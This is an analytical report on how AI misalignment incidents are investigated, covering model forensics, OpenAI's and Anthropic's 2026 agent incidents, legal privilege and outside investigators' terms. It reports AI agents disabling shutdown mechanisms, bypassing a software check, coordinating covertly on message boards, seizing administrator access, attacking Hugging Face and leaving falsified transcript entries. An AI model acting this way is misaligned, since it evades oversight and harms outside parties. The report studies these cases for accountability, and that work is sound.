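*Deviant Machines* treats what a model did and why it did it as separate questions that need separate evidence, and the second takes longer to answer. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a day. Its in-depth analysis was still under way on 31 August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and came out in September, about six weeks after the discovery.

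Researchers call this kind of follow-up model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the subject, uses the example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, and was perhaps trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive actions until a person approves them may be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will probably find a way around the filter. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. (On this definition, a misalignment incident can turn out to be a mistake.)

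The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. Some of the other explanations are less reassuring. For example, the essay attributes risky actions by Claude Mythos Preview to an overzealous drive to finish the user's task, while Anthropic describes reckless behaviour by the same model as a form of misalignment. Investigators could agree on all the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether the explanation is benign.

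*Model Incrimination*, a research paper on how to settle such cases, describes a two-step method and applies it in six test environments where models behave in worrying ways. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations. They then change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. The second step is necessary because the reasoning may not reflect what drove the behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic similarly say that the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against it directly.

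The essay illustrates the method with a case study in which researchers asked a model called Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The software already contained many errors that the check would block. In 13% of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it remarked on how much work the fixes would be, which suggested laziness. The model also cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was being lazy. Another possible explanation was that the model thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, but it never gave that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider.

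The researchers then tested whether the model was also trying to hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide its cheating should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi K2 did not. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, in the sense of knowing that the developer would disapprove. They conceded that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it. The method worked well for ruling out explanations, but less well for establishing that a model had no bad intent.

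This work can change a finding substantially, as it did for Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic's July report described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, mainly because the models had written that they believed the internet around them was simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. Part of the new evidence came from showing Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the surrounding task. It judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1% that it had clearly judged that way during the incident.

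Anthropic also reran the model from points inside the original transcript, with small changes. Just before the model committed to uploading the malicious software, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against the target about as often as before. It gave up that route only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. This is fairly strong evidence that confusion alone does not explain what the model did. The explanation remains incomplete because Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

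### What containment removes

None of these reruns was possible for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to research after the incident. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Wijk's team had to infer why the model acted as it did from transcripts with gaps and some falsified entries.

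OpenAI understandably locked away a model that had just helped break into another company, but this leaves important claims about the cause untested, including OpenAI's view that seemingly impossible tasks contributed. The direct test would be to give the same model similar tasks that it can solve and see whether it still looks for ways to cheat.

Investigators would need more than access to the model for a full rerun. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the transcript and a copy of the files the agent was working with as the minimum that a developer must keep. Even then, the agent may have used outside services that no longer respond in the same way, so investigators may need another AI model to imitate them. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents reacted to one another and to several companies' live systems, and those companies have since repaired most of those systems.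 Smaller experiments should still be possible, because OpenAI encrypted the model and has not said that it deleted it. OpenAI could presumably run the model again if it can build a sealed environment that it trusts to contain it.

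## How company decisions and legal advice slow an investigation

OpenAI began its inquiry late, although its own staff had seen parts of the problem well before July. Gaps in the records and the volume of text explain why an inquiry takes weeks once it has begun, but not why this one started so late.

### Warnings that did not start an inquiry

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI mentions this in one sentence of its account of the weeks before the attack and does not say what the team did next.

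A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking evaluation and found that agents were using OpenAI's software store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the store's software a day earlier.

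It is therefore hard to understand why the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, or did not see why it mattered, during the repairs of early July. Responders had identified it eight days before, and another team had seen it in May, but the information never reached the people who most needed it before testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company had received earlier warnings from the May sighting, about six weeks before the break-in, and the 27 June alert, 14 days before it. Still, stopping the June run might only have postponed the attack, because agents built a new message board within days of the July repairs.

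Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. They may have been harder to recognize at the time, because the evaluation asked agents to find and exploit software flaws, so a scan of the network could have looked like the test working as intended. The alert also came on a Saturday, though it is unclear whether that mattered.

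OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause or end the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff do not answer quickly. These plans suggest what the company lacked in June, when it was presumably unclear who could stop a run.

METR and Redwood could not have found out why the May warning went no further. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune reported a shorter window, starting on 7 July. Both windows exclude late May. OpenAI limited its own report to technical lessons and says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents.

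### Security breach or misalignment

How staff label an incident affects who takes charge of it and how fast they move. OpenAI labelled two of its 2026 cases differently. When agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, OpenAI treated this as misalignment, similar to examples it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI handled the other case, the Hugging Face attack, under a traditional security playbook.

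Under that playbook, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made a public statement within two days of the alert. Teams across the company joined the response and reported regularly to executives, and outside lawyers and forensic experts also helped. Reuters reported that, by contrast, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face fallout. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

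OpenAI says in its defence that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web partly accepts this. OpenAI has signed an EU code with reporting deadlines for serious security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

There is a good practical reason to have separate procedures for intrusions and for models that cheat in training. An intruder had live credentials from Hugging Face, and the company needed to act within hours. Models often find ways to cheat in training, and a security team that treated every case as an emergency would soon have no time for real emergencies.

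Staff have to choose the label before they know whether anyone was harmed. If they choose "misalignment", they are less likely to look for a victim, and so less likely to discover that the label was wrong. The message board in May looked like strange model behaviour with no effect on outsiders, though the wiki presumably has an owner who might have wanted to know where 18,000 posts came from. Less than two months later, agents used a similar board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which suggests that either label alone would have been incomplete.

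OpenAI is developing escalation rules that would depend more on what a model does. They cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, whether or not there is a known victim. The team saw both in May. A similar sighting should therefore lead to escalation in future, unless OpenAI sets the severity levels too high to include it.

### Commercial pressure

Developers test models before release partly to decide which safeguards they need. Halting a test can therefore delay a product, so managers have a reason to keep tests running or restart them quickly. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days after it found that agents had taken administrator control of internal software. Jackson and Ford see a wider conflict of interest, because a company with financial and institutional reasons to want a mild verdict chose the investigators and decided what they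 saw.

It is much harder to show that money influenced any particular decision. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for sale, so stopping its test would not obviously have delayed a launch. OpenAI accepted commercial costs after the attack became public. Axios reported in August that the company was pausing some model work and delaying the release of its next model, Astra.

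Commercial pressure may have been stronger in June, when no customer or regulator knew that anything was wrong, but the timing alone can't establish this. Messages from around the 7 July restart would be better evidence, especially if they show who asked for the restart and whether anyone brought up a release date. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, so some of those messages may become public.

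### The Tumbler Ridge decision

A developer also has to decide when a finding is serious enough to report to outsiders. One painful example involves a user of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

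OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). A spokesperson said the conversations had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account.

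*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed 30 lawsuits in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. One complaint claims "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him made the decision. The phrase is a legal term for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that public relations played no role.

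The two sides may agree on more than it seems. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so the investigators could have called this one credible while the company correctly found that it did not meet the company's threshold. The two sides disagree more sharply about who made the decision and why, and the courts have not yet resolved that dispute.

Whoever decided, the threshold looks poorly suited to deciding when to tell the police. Chat logs may show that somebody is thinking about violence, but they seldom show when it will happen. The police might have known things about Van Rootselaar that OpenAI did not, and they could have looked into her circumstances in ways a software company cannot. Banning her account also didn't keep her off the service, because she opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

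A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Some people write violent fiction or say terrible things when they are upset, and a report could send the police to their homes. Kwon mentions the need to protect users' privacy. Privacy is a serious reason for caution, but it would be a much weaker defence if people responsible for the company's image made the choice, as the lawsuits allege.

### Why lawyers hire the investigators

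When a company discovers a security breach, it often calls a lawyer first. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that companies do this so that the lawyer can hire the forensic firm that examines the computers, in the hope of keeping the firm's findings out of court. The company, the lawyer and the forensic firm usually all sign one contract.

US law offers two overlapping protections against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, and it can extend to a technical expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. The work-product rule covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. A court can still order disclosure of work product if an opponent substantially needs it and can't reasonably get an equivalent.

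The central case on staff interviews is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had learned of questionable payments to foreign officials, and its lawyers asked employees about them. The tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege could cover what employees told the company's lawyers, even when they were not senior managers.

The ruling protects conversations with lawyers, but not the facts discussed in them. Suppose one of OpenAI's on-call staff told a lawyer why they had let the run continue on 27 June. Privilege would probably cover that conversation, but an opposing party could still ask the employee under oath what they had done and why. Discussing the alert with a lawyer would not make the alert itself secret.

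A forensic report is harder to protect because a company usually needs one even if nobody sues. Capital One, a US bank, learned this after a 2019 breach that exposed the data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering the breach, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they brought in Mandiant, a security company. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of the failed defences and advice on repairs. The report went to Debevoise first, then to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

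In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on its data breach to customers who were suing. The court found that the report was prepared mainly for business reasons, and that the bank had not shown it would have been much different without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with technical and management staff and had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and the court counted both facts against it. Some of what made the report useful for fixing the bank's security therefore made it harder to withhold from the customers.

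In 2021, another court refused to protect a report on a breach at Rutter's, a convenience store chain, because litigation could not have been the main motive for it (Morrison Foerster, *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*). Courts made companies hand over consultants' material in nine of 12 cases since 2015, according to Greenwald's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* (2025). The companies that kept theirs had run two separate efforts, one to help their lawyers and one to find and fix the breach. This costs more, and both teams may need time from the same few engineers.

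Some courts now question privilege over messages between client and lawyer if the forensic firm was copied in, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. Lawyers who read this will probably conclude that they and their clients should put less in writing.

### How privilege affects the work

Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others involved in responding to breaches. One of the researchers took notes instead of recording the calls, because early conversations suggested that people would refuse to take part if recorded. The researchers later sent participants a summary to check. They did not interview companies' in-house general counsel.

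None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half usually told the forensic firm not to write one. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now do not. A forensic investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, since the report would have to document all the mistakes.

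Skipping the report might save time at first, but several of the lawyers' other precautions slow the investigation. Some prefer to hire a forensic firm that has never worked for the client. This looks better in court, but the investigators then have to learn an unfamiliar network during a crisis. Negotiating the three-way contract between the client, the lawyers and the forensic firm can delay the start. Some lawyers also want to be on every email and call with the client. One investigator said that requests for information had to go through the lawyers and back, and that short-lived evidence could disappear in the meantime.

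The lawyers often restrict substantive discussions to a small group of decision-makers because they worry that a court will treat wide circulation as a sign that the work served ordinary business needs. Engineers who know the systems best may join a call to answer a question and then have to leave. This is odd, given that *Upjohn* extended privilege beyond senior managers.

When someone does write a report, lawyers shape it heavily. One lawyer asked for a report with no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether a report could say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a full report when the company's security had been good. If this is common, the written record will contain too many incidents that companies handled well and too few from which others could learn the most.

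The lawyers could reasonably defend some of this, because early theories are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive decided that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had started earlier. A document recording the first theory could have misled a court or the public for years.

It's hard to know how much weight to give the interviews. They show in detail how privilege can slow an investigation, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it, and they give no estimate of the days lost. The people involved also have their own interests. Forensic firms now depend on lawyers for much of their business and may resent it, while the lawyers profit from the arrangement. JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* summarises a draft commentary in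 which the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, took a similar view of privilege, arguing that the rules make investigations more expensive and discourage companies from sharing their findings with the authorities.

### From data breaches to AI developers

All of this evidence comes from ordinary data breaches, in which an outsider attacks a company. Applying it to AI developers is an inference, and there are reasons to think privilege could matter more or less to them.

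An AI developer may have more to fear from a written report than Capital One did. Capital One was the victim of an attack, whereas OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. An AI developer also has more reason to expect a lawsuit after almost any serious incident. Before the September complaints about Tumbler Ridge, Bond had counted more than 30 cases against AI companies over harm involving chatbot users. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

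However, a developer has to study its models' behaviour to train the next ones safely, with or without a lawsuit. Under the reasoning in the Capital One case, that need would make privilege harder to claim. Findings from more than a thousand transcripts would also be hard to pass on orally, and researchers who wanted to fix the training would quickly notice what was missing.

Outsiders cannot tell whether lawyers slowed OpenAI's investigation of the attack or kept any findings out of writing. OpenAI's technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", which is close to the wording lawyers use to support a claim of privilege. In an earlier public update, on 29 July, OpenAI had described CrowdStrike's job as checking the company's understanding of what the models had done, which sounds more like a business purpose. Hiring investigators to assist lawyers is common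 and is not in itself a sign of concealment. CrowdStrike told customers in 2020 that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. OpenAI did publish a detailed report, including the embarrassing alert of 27 June.

### When waiting is justified

Companies should delay disclosing some information, most obviously the details of an unfixed software flaw. But that rarely justifies keeping the whole incident secret, or hiding the flaw from those who can fix it. OpenAI reported one vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software involved, on 6 July, a day after opening the security incident. OpenAI was much slower to warn Services Australia about the Medicare portal.

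Police may also ask a company to stay quiet so that a suspect does not destroy evidence or disappear. This makes most sense when a person is behind the attack, including someone who misused an AI agent. An agent that the developer has already shut down cannot react to the news. The request should come from an identifiable agency and end when the agency no longer needs it.

Staff accused of misconduct deserve a chance to respond before their employer publishes findings about them. The dispute over Lehane shows how quickly someone can be linked to a decision they may not have made. A company has good reason to withhold names and untested accusations in fairness to individuals, but it can usually still describe the event. OpenAI did this in August when it disclosed the on-call advice of 27 June without identifying who had given it.

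A first account can also be false, as OpenAI's corrections in July showed. Dubach argues that public reporting fails when a company changes its story silently, not when it issues a correction. A dated correction shows readers what the company knew and when. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to label a first account as preliminary, but seldom a reason to publish nothing for weeks.

Each of these reasons for delay can also serve as an excuse. A justified delay protects someone besides the company, withholds only the information that would hurt them if released now, and ends with an event the company does not fully control, such as the release of a patch. It also helps to ask whether the company would have waited if the findings had been flattering.

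OpenAI's decision to leave JFrog's software unnamed until 28 July passes fairly easily. Naming it earlier could have hurt other users of the software, OpenAI disclosed the rest of the incident in the meantime, and the wait depended on a patch. The delay in telling Services Australia does much worse. A private warning would have endangered nobody, but OpenAI withheld everything and planned to do so until it considered its own investigation complete. Asking for written reports mainly when a client's security looks good fails the last question outright.

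This test is harder to apply to Tumbler Ridge. Privacy protects the user rather than the company, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to hesitate, and its decision could have been sincere but still a terrible mistake. The test can only help identify self-protection, and outsiders can apply it only if the company records its reasons when it decides.

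## How outside investigators are brought in, and on what terms

An outside investigator can read the records behind a company's decisions and check claims that the public would otherwise take on trust. The inquiry's value depends on who chose the investigator, who paid, who set the scope, what the investigator could see, and who controlled publication.

### A law firm working for the board

When people accuse an executive of misconduct, the company often hires a law firm to investigate. OpenAI did this after its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and he returned within a week. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, formed a committee that hired WilmerHale in December to review the events behind the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000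 documents.

OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024, about three months later, but published only a summary. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. OpenAI did not explain what caused the breakdown, so readers could not tell whether the old directors had overreacted or had serious grounds that fell just short of requiring dismissal.

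A law firm working for the board can ask for almost any document and question almost anyone in the company. But the company is the client, so it pays the bill and decides what to publish, and the lawyers owe their duties to it, not to the public. Publishing everything might also weaken the company's claim to legal privilege over the findings, which gives it a reason to release only a summary even when the findings are favourable. WilmerHale's findings about Altman may well have been right, but outsiders cannot check them.

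### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside safety researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It agreed terms with METR on 29 July 2026, and that evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research began a visit planned to last two days. They raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the records, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, then again for 15 and 16 August. If the work had ended on 31 July as planned, the investigators would have missed most of the relevant activity.

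METR's policy is to take no payment for such work, though it accepted free computing credits to run the AI models that read the transcripts. It does not seem short of money. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications and news, reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August. But the investigators could not have got through the transcripts in six days without the credits.

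The agreement covered seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part and what they were for, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question, since the test's designers themselves estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the test requires. A company might also like the question because the answer could shift some of the blame to the designers.

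OpenAI also set the window of dates, from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the company's software store, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Wijk and colleagues could not check whether a model had gained this access before 26 June. Nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, which probably explains why press accounts disagree about when the window began.

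Much of what an outsider would want to know fell outside these terms. The investigators could not examine:

- the agents' use of message boards in training since May, or their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
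- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well the safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had spread
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would help.

With these exclusions, the investigators could explain in detail what the agents did but could hardly find fault with anyone at OpenAI. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth, but mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had built the datasets. Those interviews were unlikely to reveal why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June or who decided to restart testing on 7 July.

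The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. They had to request datasets, and OpenAI decided what to provide. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so the two documents came out on the same day without either side confirming the other's account. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had restricted access to.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything they learned was non-public, so the agreement allowed OpenAI to cut almost any finding. These terms were still somewhat looser than those for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026). For that evaluation, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the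 published account.

OpenAI seems to have used its power over the public report fairly lightly. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim passages in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Losing that background matters more than losing the quotations, because it might have helped readers judge where the behaviour came from.

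The published report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, the investigators could have said so here. That would have warned readers without revealing what was missing.

The statement covers only redactions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these changes were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than the investigators did. But a change of emphasis can affect what readers take from a long report as much as a deleted sentence can, and no statement at the top shows where the emphasis changed.

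### What METR had asked for the day before

On 28 July, a day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate cases like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal's two parts. Investigators would first establish the nature and extent of the misbehaviour, including which safeguards were running and whether the agents would have gone further. They would then look for causes, such as a training run that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address them.

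METR wanted investigators to be able to interview staff, run every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, and read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments. It also wanted them to be able to search the training data with an AI classifier, which could show how often similar incidents had already happened in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, though this could be expensive because it means at least partly retraining a model.

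Measured against this list, the August investigators had good access to transcripts. By their third visit, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also got interviews, but only with researchers. They could not run the main model, and the terms excluded any search for causes in training.

METR wrote that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the narrower description, and its title calls it "brief". Nobody outside OpenAI has since published a full investigation. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR later asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example, but that the agreement it signed with OpenAI in November is narrower than that. The limits of the brief inquiry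 would look much more reasonable if it had led to a full one.

### How independent it was

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, and describe the three investigators as among the most respected in the field. But they see a conflict of interest in OpenAI choosing the investigators and their material, and they criticise the inquiry for having too few people and too little time. OpenAI will also decide what to do about the findings. They accept that there may be legitimate reasons for the limits on scope, but object to OpenAI setting them.

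The investigators agree with much of this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the records. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

In their report, though, Wijk and colleagues also defend the arrangement. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still going on, answered their questions and gave them more data when they asked, and they think this sets a strong precedent for other companies. They say they want to reduce the disincentives to sharing information about such incidents. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and they admit that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

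The terms support the critics on the choice of investigators, scope and access, since OpenAI decided which records to hand over. But in practice it was fairly generous with the records. When the first set of transcripts proved badly incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, which made the story worse for the company because it revealed the falsified records. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted a whitewash.

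The worry that criticism would deter invitations is also realistic. In August, OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in, and other developers could do the same after their own incidents. A harsh report might have satisfied the critics this time but kept METR from being let in after the next attack. However, the investigators wrote with the next invitation in mind, and readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been sharper. Taking no fee does not solve this problem, because METR also needs continued access to the models of the few companies it studies. In 2026, it tested one of OpenAI's models before release and helped look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

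The findings about the agents are therefore more trustworthy than a company's own account would be. They include plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators are unusually open about where they might be wrong. But the report cannot support any conclusion about whether OpenAI's managers behaved well, because the terms of the investigation excluded that question. Calling the attack "independently investigated" would be misleading without adding that this applies to the agents and not to the company.

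### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR wider terms for its own incidents. On 9 September, it announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Anthropic says the agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the length as eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

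The Anthropic cases are also far simpler. Each of the four incidents involved one agent working alone, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. METR had eight weeks for these four incidents, while the team at OpenAI had six days for an attack by about 700 agents. METR can also read beyond the incident dates to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which OpenAI's window prevented.

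Gathering records for the inquiry led Anthropic's staff to the fourth incident before METR had reported anything. It is less clear what METR itself has found. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR listed no report on the incidents as of 23 November, but the list also omits its August report on the Hugging Face attack, so this is weak evidence that no report exists. METR did publish a study of Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the study covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

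Anthropic gave METR ongoing access inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models are built.

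The November study gives some idea of what METR can publish about Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and polled them on Slack. It then published an estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and described unreleased models by codename. This information is sensitive, and some readers found it alarming. But rapid progress may also impress investors, so publishing it is only a partial test of METR's freedom. Publishing an account of staff ignoring warnings before an incident would be a much stronger test.

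### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models for safety risks, and with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to have its safety controls independently assessed.

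METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

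None of this is an investigation of a past incident. METR may come across behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents in the training run, but the announced terms do not include investigating how OpenAI handled the May sighting, the June alert or the Medicare portal. They also do not include checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

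Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It may examine only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

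That promise is more precise than the one METR and Redwood had in August, but it may be hard to enforce, because a damaging fact about a model's training is often also a trade secret. OpenAI could withhold such a fact on permitted grounds, and Apollo would struggle to show that the real reason was embarrassment.

The rules about talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. What an employee tells Apollo can appear in its report only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

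Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and publish if it found one. If the logs were inconclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect the company from unchecked rumours, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But an engineer who was not on the approved list could not raise the problem with Apollo privately, even though people with bad news about their employer need privacy most.

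### Objections to the November terms

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the four organisations' narrow scopes. She said that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In her view, interviews help because staff can tell investigators what they have missed.

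Lack of access to Slack is a much bigger obstacle to investigating an incident than to testing a model's behaviour, where it may be tolerable. Internal messages would be the most natural place to find out whether the team that saw the message board in May warned anyone, and what people said before testing resumed in July, since neither can be learned from a transcript of an agent's work.

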